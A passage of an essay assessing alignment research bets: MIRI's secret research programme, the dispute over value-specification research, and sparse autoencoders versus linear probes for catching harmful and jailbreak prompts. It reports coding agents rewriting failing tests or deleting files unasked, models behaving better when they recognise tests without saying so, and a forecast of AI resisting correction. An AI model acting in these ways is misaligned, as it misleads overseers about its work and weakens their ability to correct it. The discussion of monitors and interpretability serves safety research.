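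Sabien could still be right about the internal odds. People at MIRI may have given the programme a 10% chance of success and also expected it to last for many years. But nobody outside MIRI can check this, and people often misremember their own forecasts. The 2018 announcement does not settle the question, because Soares wrote only that it was "very possible" to resolve enough confusion in time. One donor could read that as a 10% chance and another as 60%.

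Good calibration would not be enough to defend the bet. A group that correctly gives every project a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated but may still be choosing bad projects. Sabien would also have to show that the idea was promising compared with what else MIRI could have done. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most other approaches, so in their view they were giving up little, though outsiders might disagree. In 2019 a group that included MIRI's Scott Garrabrant published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on how a trained system might come to pursue goals of its own. MIRI was delighted with the research that others did in response. Anyone can read the paper, but we can't tell whether more work of that kind would have been a better use of the money.

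I don't think this evidence shows that the bet was bad, though nobody outside MIRI has the evidence to call it a good one.

### Why MIRI kept the research private

Soares was worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build powerful AI sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of one rounded value, so the square root of 2 might be stored as "between 1.41 and 1.42". The bounds show how large the error could be, but they do not make calculations faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, publishing could be dangerous. Soares thought it was very hard to tell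 in advance which they would be.

The worry was reasonable for this programme in particular, because MIRI was looking for a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent, and AI companies would probably have been interested in one. Soares said that MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, but others could have tried to improve on whatever it found.

He had other reasons too. Researchers reported that they thought more freely when they didn't have to consider whether each new idea was safe to share, and MIRI didn't want to spend time explaining half-finished work. The policy allowed exceptions. In *What I'll Be Doing at MIRI*, a new researcher wrote that he and MIRI had agreed that his agenda could be public.

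MIRI kept the research secret partly to avoid speeding up AI. Soares acknowledged that this danger matters less if powerful AI is already close, since MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone. Two years later, MIRI gave up on the programme, partly because it was too slow for the time that seemed to be left. That judgement also weakened this reason for secrecy, but did not remove it, because people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if little time was left.

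When MIRI announced the policy in 2018, it warned that secrecy would make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved support. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors had objected to the policy or felt unable to judge the research. The fundraiser brought in about $601,000 of the $1 million MIRI wanted. MIRI also listed other possible causes of the shortfall, such as low cryptocurrency prices and changes to US tax law, and didn't know how much each had mattered.

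Donors who kept giving had to rely on trust. A manager who recommended a $50,000 grant to MIRI in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) round argued that its staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status. He took this as a sign of integrity and a reason to expect them to be right often, even when he could not understand what they were doing. That is a fair reason to fund somebody, but a donor who reasons this way cannot notice that a project is going badly until the people running it say so. He also cited the support of other funders he trusted, who may have been relying on trust themselves.

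A donor who reviewed AI safety groups every year pointed out that a group may also publish nothing because it has produced nothing worth publishing, or because its members enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. Nothing suggests that MIRI was dishonest, but outsiders can't distinguish an honest group with dangerous results from one with no results.

MIRI's fear of speeding up AI is a much stronger reason for withholding its research ideas than for withholding its estimate of the programme's chance of success. An AI company could not build anything from knowing that MIRI put that chance at, say, 15%. Rivals might have inferred from a high estimate that the approach was promising, but MIRI had already said publicly how excited it was.

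Sabien has said that people overrate the role of this fear. He says the main reason MIRI does not publish complete lists of its projects and budgets is that it wants to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one at length. He accepts that donors who want more detail should give elsewhere. This position is consistent, but those donors then have no reason to accept his word that the bet was right.

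### What MIRI could have recorded

The easiest way for MIRI to publish a forecast without revealing its research would have been to give a probability for an event that disclosed no details of the work. In November 2018, it could have given an 85% chance that the programme would still be its main research focus at the end of 2020. Anyone could have scored that forecast two years later. MIRI has since published similar forecasts. In a 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated when AI would reach roughly human-level general ability, and MIRI reported a median of nine years.

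MIRI could have used sealed forecasts for its secret "short-term feats". Its researchers would list the feats in a file, with a date and a probability for each, and run the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same string. MIRI would publish the string immediately and the file some years later, when readers could run the function and confirm that nobody had changed the forecasts. The file should also contain a long run of random characters. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the wording of a forecast could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the string matched.

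A dishonest group could seal ten contradictory forecasts in separate files and open only the file whose forecast came true. To prevent this, any group that seals forecasts should put them all in one file and announce the opening date in advance.

If some feats were still too dangerous to reveal on that date, MIRI could have shown the list to a trusted outsider, who would report only how many the team had achieved on time. This would not have departed far from Soares's policy, since he had mentioned sharing findings with other closed safety research groups. The outsider would have needed enough expertise to recognize trivial feats, because a team can always meet its milestones by choosing easy ones.

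The list could also have included a rule for stopping, such as a commitment to move half the team to other work if it had achieved fewer than two of the feats by December 2019. MIRI did eventually stop, but may have done so a year too late. A written rule would have let critics check, without relying on hindsight, whether MIRI had already missed its own standard when it decided to keep hiring.

A team can seal a new list of milestones whenever its plans change, as long as it keeps the old one, and it does not have to persuade anybody that the list is good. This responds to two objections researchers could raise: that exploratory work changes direction too often for fixed milestones, and that having to meet them would bring back the pressure MIRI was trying to escape. MIRI already did something similar for hiring. At the end of 2017 it announced a goal of about ten new research staff in two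 years, and in December 2019 it reported that it had hired eight and that a ninth would start in February.

The commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* suggested even simpler records for projects too dangerous to describe, such as the hours spent on each, the general kind of project, and whether it was still running. These records would have given a much better estimate of the programme's cost than MIRI's total budget does.

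If the forecasts were precise, these records would show what MIRI expected and how far it got, but not whether the new foundations would have made powerful AI safer if MIRI had found them. Precision matters because people can argue for years about what even a fully published prediction meant.

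## Research on specifying values and the dispute over what it had predicted

One such argument concerns a hypothetical household robot that is told to go to a door across the room and walks straight through a vase on the way. The robot is doing what it was trained to do. Its designers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to prefer those that score well on a formula called the reward function. Their formula gave points for reaching the door but left out vases, so the robot gained nothing by walking around one.

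Researchers call this kind of damage a "side effect". They call the wider task of telling a machine what people want "value specification". Nobody can rule out side effects one at a time, because the list of things a robot should leave alone is endless. By 2019 the vase was a stock example. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, had already used it to introduce a puzzle in which a program earns points only for reaching a goal but should avoid irreversible damage on the way.

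### Inferring preferences from an unbroken vase

In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov proposed a way around the endless list. They explained that people forget to mention the vase because it is already the way they want it, so a robot can learn something about their preferences by looking at how things are. If a fragile vase has survived in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been taking care not to break it.

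*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. The robot sees the room once, when it starts work. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some number of steps, and that a set of unknown weights, θ, describes how much she cares about certain features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. For any given weights, the algorithm assumes that the probability of Alice taking an action is proportional to *e*^*Q*, where *Q* measures how well she can expect to do after taking it. She therefore chooses almost at random between options that are about equally good, and nearly always avoids one that is much worse.

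The algorithm then considers every past that could have produced the room as it looks now, and searches for the weights that make this room most likely:

*p*(room | θ) = the sum of *p*(history | θ) over all histories that end in this room

Finally, the robot adds Alice's inferred weights to the ones its designers wrote down, and plans with the total.

An example with invented numbers shows why one look can be enough. Suppose half of the shortest routes across the room go through the vase, and Alice has crossed ten times. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If she cares a lot, it almost certainly survives, so an intact vase is about a thousand times more likely than if she doesn't care. But if none of her routes goes near the vase, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

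Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three simpler methods in small grid worlds.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for making states unreachable | Inferring Alice's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks underfoot | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
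| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward leaves out the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple test, the robot had no instructions, saw two apples in a basket and started picking more. In the last test, Alice never goes near the vase. Shah and colleagues found that the robot did avoid this vase when they didn't tell it where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which she would have passed the vase.

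In these demonstrations, the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had chosen the relevant features by hand, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a follow-up in which an algorithm learned to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot of it balancing.

Today's leading AI systems did not get their common sense from this method. They learned much of it from humans, in the kind of training Dewey had preferred to MIRI's research.

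### Barnett's charge

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had joined the online discussions of alignment in 2019, used Shah and Krasheninnikov's 2019 blog post to accuse the field of misremembering its past. He asked readers to imagine that somebody builds a cleaning robot between 2024 and 2029. It cleans the room well, breaks no vases, respects basic moral norms and lets its owner shut it down. Barnett argued that, on a plain reading of the post, this robot would mean that a substantial part of the alignment problem had been solved. But he expected many people on the forum LessWrong, perhaps most, to answer that nobody had thought this was the hard part.

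Barnett chose the post because he considered it typical, and he quoted a sentence where Shah and Krasheninnikov said they were not discussing robustness, meaning whether a system still behaves well in unfamiliar situations. That made it harder to claim afterwards that they had been worried about robustness. Barnett agreed that alignment might still be hard for other reasons, but he objected to people changing their account of the problem without admitting that they had changed their minds.

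With text and code, the leading language models of 2025 and 2026 mostly behave like Barnett's robot. People leave nearly everything out of their instructions, and the models usually fill the gaps sensibly. Somebody who asks for a shorter version of a report doesn't have to add that the facts should stay the same. But the models still do the kind of damage Shah and Krasheninnikov described. Coding agents sometimes make a failing test pass by rewriting the test, or delete files without being asked. If the user then asks whether this was what they wanted, the same model will often say no, so better knowledge of people's wishes won't fix every case.

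Defenders of agent foundations can say that AI developed differently than MIRI's work required. In the vase dispute, people mostly agree about how AI developed but disagree about what the research was for. If researchers knew in 2019 that robots would easily learn to spare vases, studying the problem was a poor use of their time. If they thought it would be hard, the research was a reasonable bet, but they should now be more optimistic about alignment than they were. Supporters can reasonably hold either position, but they are changing the description of the bet to suit the question if they say it looked hard when defending the research and easy when asked whether they have become more optimistic.

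But the people who defended research on vases may not be the ones who now call it unimportant. Barnett accused a community, and several of its members answered only for themselves.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, had the best answer, because anyone can check it against his public writing from 2014 to 2020. He said he had repeatedly written that, long before AI systems became catastrophically dangerous, they would be good at predicting which behaviour people would approve of. He was more worried that AI might propose actions too complicated for people to evaluate, or behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. He invited readers to send him any passages that contradicted this account.

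He also listed his mistakes. In 2018 and 2019 he had mainly expected advanced AI to resemble AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned almost entirely by reinforcement learning. By 2023 he thought he had been wrong. AI companies have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, so the view he withdrew looks more plausible now than it did in 2023.

Christiano's most precise evidence was a set of forecasts from the autumn of 2018. He had given a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks would produce transformative AI by 2028. Transformative AI meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and short tasks were those that took less than about 5,000 words of work, graded by people or a cheap substitute. He gave another 7.5% chance that such training would produce capable enough models by 2028 but that companies would need five to ten more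 years to build them into research and development.

Nobody can score these forecasts until the end of 2028. If the first one comes true, its Brier penalty will be 0.86, which looks bad, but he will have given the outcome 7.5 times the probability that somebody who said 1% did. He cares about this comparison because he believes he gave the possibility more weight than almost anyone else in machine learning. The forecasts are a weaker answer to Barnett than his essays are, because they concern how and when powerful AI will arrive, which is no evidence of what he thought about vases, and because most readers in 2023 had only his own account of them. He also said that by 2017 he had expected training on human ratings to work well for language models, but that this was not clear from his public writing.

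Barnett accepted that Christiano's past views looked better than most, and that he himself had overgeneralized about alignment researchers. He added that Christiano's views had spread much less widely than the pessimistic ones.

Shah answered by describing how his own views had changed. When he joined the field in late 2017, he thought of alignment as the problem of writing down the right goal for an AI to pursue, and one of his main worries was that a small error in the goal would ruin the result. He now called that framing "clearly wrong". He thought his worry about such errors had lasted until around mid-2019, a few months after the blog post. He then continued some projects that had started from this worry, partly because he likes to finish things and partly because he had a doctoral thesis to write. He would also bet that he had sometimes said the worry was no longer important while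 defending the projects "from some other perspective".

Shah describes what Barnett was complaining about, and thinks he probably did it himself. Nothing in his account suggests that he meant to deceive anyone. A researcher who has spent a year on a project usually knows several reasons for it, and when the first weakens, can move to the second without noticing that the case for the project has weakened too.

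The later publications give more space to a second reason, the expense of human feedback. AIhub's 2021 article points out that people had to make 750 comparisons to train a simulated cheetah to run forward, while learning from a snapshot needed no human feedback. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, also mentions this expense. Saving money is a real benefit but a different one from sparing vases, so a critic can fairly ask for separate evidence about each.

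Other participants in the 2023 discussion pointed to objections from the time. One quoted an old comment on a different proposal for protecting vases, which gave the robot a list of permitted changes. The commenter had written that this might help with housecleaning robots but "likely stops being helpful somewhere between" them and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The same participant mentioned a 2019 list of 30 sources of AI risk, in which only one entry was about mistakes in specifying goals. Barnett counted two, one of them third on the list, though the entries weren't ranked. A member of Shah's lab thought they had probably told him that this kind of work didn't seem very important, but this was a guess about their past views.

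The old comment shows that at least one person doubted this kind of research before knowing how it would turn out. Barnett answered that the objectors had made only half of the claim he was asking about. He remembered many people saying that a method would fail for superintelligence, but few adding that it would be easy to make an AI of roughly human ability behave well. The distinction is fair, because someone can predict the first without predicting the second.

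Another participant asked what people who had made no prediction about human-level AI should change their minds about. Barnett gave two reasons for them to be more optimistic. Well-behaved AI of about human ability could help researchers align its successors, and a method that works better than expected at one level will probably work somewhat better at the next. Both are plausible, but they are new arguments about the future of AI, so someone can reject them without misdescribing the past.

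### Whether MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a similar charge against Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, then MIRI's head of communications. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the device granting the wish throws her out. Many readers took this to mean that AI would lack common sense, but GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, clearly had a good deal of it.

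The argument distinguishes three things an AI might do: understand what people value, give people reliable judgments of which outcomes are good in a form they can use, and try to bring about good outcomes itself. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand what people value, and had always thought it would be hard to make an AI try to bring about good outcomes. He argued that MIRI had also thought it would be hard to get reliable, usable judgments from an AI, and that GPT-4 had come close to ordinary human performance at giving them.

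He had quotations to support this. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the story "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about, which is the same problem as in the vase example.

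Bensinger replied with quotations of his own. One of MIRI's early papers said explicitly that software able to understand language might still act on a wrong version of what its programmers intended. The paper added that people understand that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match people in science. But he said MIRI had never thought that poor language skills were a large part of the problem. He was fairly sure that if somebody had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master language early, Yudkowsky would not have replied that this solved a major part of alignment.

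Bensinger's test addresses the right question, but nobody can run it, and he and Yudkowsky are both asking readers to trust a judgment about what someone would have said fifteen years earlier. Bensinger's quotation is an answer to anyone who claims that MIRI expected AI not to understand people, but a weaker one to Barnett, who had already conceded that point and was asking what AI would do.

Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone had asked MIRI back then whether a superintelligence would be good at predicting human text, "I guarantee we would have said yes." He wished somebody had archived the old conversations so that he could prove it. He also argued that GPT-4's moral common sense gave little reason for hope. He wanted a very powerful AI to have aims such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world, and he thought an AI would not find these in human writing because people do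 not have such values. Another commenter replied that people write about those ideas all the time. This part of the dispute is about how useful GPT-4's abilities are, so old quotations cannot settle it.

Barnett wrote a year later that he had not changed his mind, but that his careless wording had led many people to misread him in a predictable way. He had added a warning at the top of the post about what he was not claiming. If readers can misunderstand a post within days while its author is there to correct them, they can easily misunderstand one from 2008.

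### What old texts can settle

Quoting a text from the period sometimes changes a participant's mind. *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, a page of his AI Alignment Forum contributions, includes an exchange with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about what people had expected around 2015. Kokotajlo had assumed that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had no particular opinion on whether AI would understand people before it could act independently. Barnett quoted a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* suggesting that the two would develop together. Kokotajlo replied that "it was an update for me", and that today's models, which understand a lot but are still poor at acting on their own, should therefore have come as a welcome surprise to Bostrom.

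The text helped because it addressed the disputed point and its author had no reason to hide his view. Old texts are less helpful when readers disagree about what they meant. In 2010, for example, someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky called it well said. Barnett took this as some support for the view that MIRI had expected AI to understand language only very late. Another reader, who had the same words and date, went back to the original discussion and argued that the remark was about how quickly the ability to control the Earth's destiny would follow the ability to understand language. An author's later explanation doesn't settle such a dispute either, because hindsight bias distorts memory. One reviewer of Barnett's post argued that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 probably knows what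 they say better than someone who last read them in 2008.

A text can also clearly state a motive that was not the author's main one. The 2019 paper opens with the difficulty of specifying rewards that avoid side effects. Shah warned against relying too much on the motives stated in conference papers, or in blog posts addressed to machine-learning researchers. He had heard of a reviewer who called a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because its authors were motivated by the safety of very advanced AI, which the reviewer did not believe in. Authors who expect such reviews have good reason to write about side effects, such as broken vases, rather than about very advanced AI.

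This excuse could protect almost any paper, since outsiders rarely know what its authors would have written for a friendlier audience, but in Shah's case they can find out. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) records that he published two posts about the paper. He wrote the second for alignment researchers and said in it that he was aiming to prevent some bad outcomes, not every catastrophe. He told a commenter that the idea seemed important but that he did not have "a story for how it leads to us solving AI safety".

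The second post supports Shah's warning, because he was more modest about the work when writing for people who shared his concerns. It also partly supports Barnett's position. Shah wrote there that the most concrete path he could see to a good future involved AI systems that understood common sense and human norms well, and that inferring preferences from the world might be a crucial part of getting such systems. Language models have since acquired much of that understanding by other means. By his own 2019 account, this should count as progress, although it also means that his method was less necessary than he had hoped.

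Critics can rarely make such a clear comparison for a whole field. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They had an interest in saying so, since they were answering critics who say their company's work will destroy the world, but the complaint is accurate. It also limits Barnett's earlier charge, because without a shared text a critic can show that Shah, Soares or Bostrom changed position, but not that the field did.

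Researchers could shorten these disputes by stating at the start of each project what would make it unnecessary. In 2019 Shah and Krasheninnikov could have written, "If ordinary training teaches robots to avoid breaking vases by 2025, our method will not be needed." Because that sentence doesn't mention superintelligence, a reviewer who disliked the topic would have had no reason to object.

Newer accounts of the problem need such a sentence even more. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to start resisting correction only when they become about as good as people at pursuing goals on their own, and he thinks it may by then be "too late or almost too late" to respond. He could be right, and he has said openly that good behaviour before then would not count against this view. To judge whether research based on this expectation is a good bet, a funder will have to ask what else it predicts about systems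 that people can already study.

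## Sparse autoencoders, an agenda tested in the world it was meant for

Mechanistic interpretability researchers work on systems that people can already study. They try to work out what a trained neural network is doing from its internal activity, so that they can detect, for example, when a model is deceiving its users. The agenda depended on advanced AI consisting of large neural networks, which is how AI developed. If a method disappoints, its supporters therefore cannot blame the course of AI development.

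In 2024 much of the field was working on one method, the sparse autoencoder. A language model's activity at any one stage of processing a word is a list of several thousand numbers. Individual neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

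A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the list as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *x* is the original list, *b* is a constant, each *d* is the fixed pattern of numbers for one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. A dictionary may hold over 100,000 features, but for any one word nearly every *f* is zero. The autoencoder learns the dictionary by keeping this total small:

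error in rebuilding *x* + λ × number of active features

The constant λ sets the penalty for using an extra feature. Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents, such as a question mark.

The greatest hope was that these features would be the network's own concepts. People could then check the whole list to make sure none was dangerous, a plan known as enumerative safety. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

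### The test against a linear probe

A year later, in March 2025, the team changed its mind. In the post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that nobody knows a network's true features, so nobody can check a dictionary against them. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. So the team picked a practical task, recognising when a user is asking a language model for something harmful.

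The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. Linear probing is one of the simplest and least compute-intensive methods in the field. The autoencoder method did the same with a few of the autoencoder's features in place of the numbers in *x*.

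The team expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses thousands of numbers can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a few meaningful features should capture little besides the concept.

They trained both methods on 4,046 prompts, using the activity of Gemma 2, one of Google's language models. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Other prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a nasty text. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

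The score was the chance that a random harmful prompt is rated above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, "the opposite of what we predicted". Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

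Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x*. Using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 with *x* itself. The reconstruction had lost information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but was needed for unfamiliar ones.

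A score of 0.95 would have looked impressive in a paper that did not mention the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported the same comparison on many datasets and under difficult conditions, such as mislabelled examples. Averaged across datasets, the autoencoder's features did worse under every condition. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't reliably improve the results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recalled that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline, which was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!"

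The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But other teams had also reported poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to make models forget things, to steer their behaviour, or to detect deception. Smith and colleagues considered each failure weak evidence. They were more worried by how few clear successes there were for a method that was supposed to be a big step forward.

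They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They kept the method as a tool and said they might return to the research if someone made significant progress on the method's main flaws or if they found an especially important and tractable direction.

### What the baseline measured

A baseline shows whether something else would have worked better. DeepMind tested the autoencoder and a linear probe on the same task, so their scores gave direct evidence about both *q*, the chance that the method helps, and *R*, the return on the alternative. The probe also needed far fewer resources.

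Supporters also can't explain the test's result by saying that AI developed in the wrong direction. Many leading models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Google DeepMind's team has acknowledged that most interpretability methods do not carry over to these models. But the features did worse than the baseline even at recognising harmful requests in Gemma 2, which required no chain of reasoning.

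Duhem's problem remains because the failure has several possible explanations. Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary may lack the right ones, or that the accidental patterns may have features of their own. Better training could fix only some of these problems, so a researcher deciding whether to repair the method needs to know which explanation is right, but a funder who wants to catch harmful requests doesn't.

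One commenter thought the comparison was unfair. The researchers had started with a human concept and looked for it in the network, which is what a linear probe is for, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to find the concepts the network uses. The network might represent harm slightly differently from people. The commenter suggested testing whether features could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request. That would be a better test of whether the features are the network's own concepts, but it would not support the claim that they help with this task, which the team had predicted before seeing the results.

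The comparison was unfair to the autoencoder in another way, because the autoencoder had helped the team clean the data for the linear probe. One of the autoencoder's features separated harmful from harmless prompts suspiciously well. It responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The probe might have relied on such accidental differences if the team had not removed them. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar differences by simpler means, so the autoencoder was useful here but perhaps not necessary.

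None of this would have helped outsiders if the researchers hadn't published their results. Kantamneni and colleagues remarked that few negative results had been published. Suppose that 20 teams each try a useless method on one task, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 64%, and if only the successful teams publish, the method's record looks perfect.

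### Researchers who had hoped for less

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that people who had counted on enumerative safety probably did have "a big update to make", but he had never counted on it. He thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, a vague understanding of a network should already be useful. He had treated sparse autoencoders as a sophisticated way of sorting activity into clusters.

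Marks anticipated the suspicion that he too was redescribing a bet after losing it, so he quoted his earlier statements. In one, from April 2024, he described this idea as a core thesis of his research. Another was a private message to Nanda, who could check the quotation. Few participants in the dispute about value specification had evidence this direct.

Marks also described a task where he thought the method had an advantage. Suppose a program guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on their gender. The usual remedy is to collect examples in which gender and profession don't go together. Marks and his colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find and remove the features related to gender, without any such examples. He conceded that deleting certain words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought. He still expected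 the method to matter where researchers cannot get the right examples, and another participant asked whether that would ever happen in practice.

Marks's claim is narrower than enumerative safety and much easier to test. To challenge it, a critic needs a task where nobody can collect the right examples, and a rival method that works without them.

DeepMind's team also continued to see sparse autoencoders as a source of hypotheses. In one project it cited, researchers ran an open model on answers from several chatbots, looked at which features were active, and found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious. Anthropic has also kept working on the method. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability posts, lists a June 2026 update on a new variant.

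### Giving up on a full explanation

In December 2025, DeepMind's team went further and dropped the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed working on specific safety problems and measuring progress with proxy tasks, tests whose results should track the real goal.

They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a network's activity with a given number of features. Perfect accuracy would have been wonderful, but they could not say how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. They said openly that they thought they had made "significant tactical errors" and learned little in the first six months about whether the method could do what they wanted.

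Starting work on sparse autoencoders in 2023 was a reasonable bet, since superposition was a widely accepted problem and the method was a plausible solution. Continuing through 2024 without comparing the method to a linear probe is harder to defend. The probe was already a standard tool, so critics do not need hindsight to say the comparison should have come sooner.

Nanda and colleagues cited Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the work they now wanted. The model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Without anything close to a full explanation of the network, researchers found a pattern in its activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate rose to about 8%.

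Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who only read their outputs may miss problems. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved in real incidents, and a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce.

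The evidence for dropping the goal of a full explanation is weaker than the evidence against sparse autoencoders, because no rival method beat full explanation on a shared task. Both teams judged that progress was slow and that their time had better uses, though Nanda and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out success with more time and investment. This raises Feyerabend's question again, and the teams answered it as funders would, by pointing to other work they could do now.

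Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, commented that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He has some earlier evidence for this, because he left interpretability out of a list of research problems he helped write in 2021. But the omission is a vague forecast, with no probability or date to score.

### Progress or retreat

Sparse autoencoder research in 2024 fits Lakatos's description of a degenerating programme quite well. Researchers kept getting better at a problem they had set themselves, which was to reconstruct a model's activity from a small number of features, but these improvements predicted performance on practical tasks poorly. DeepMind's team derived a prediction about one such task, and it turned out to be wrong.

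The wider agenda has done better. Its central claim is that people can learn things from a network's internal activity that its outputs do not reveal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) keeps the basic plan of a sparse autoencoder but replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of a language model turns a list of numbers from the network's internal activity into a written description, and a second copy reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together until the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals.

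The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark where AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. Kantamneni, who a year earlier had shown simple probes outperforming sparse autoencoders, was one of the lead researchers, and Marks also took part.

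This is a progressive shift, because the new version of the method did something the old one had not and won a comparison it could have lost. DeepMind's team had also called the general approach promising in December 2025, five months before Anthropic published its result. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

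But supporters can give the agenda too much credit. If its central claim is only that something inside a network is useful, then the fact that the linear probe outperformed sparse autoencoders also counts as a success for interpretability, and it is hard to imagine a result that would count as a failure.

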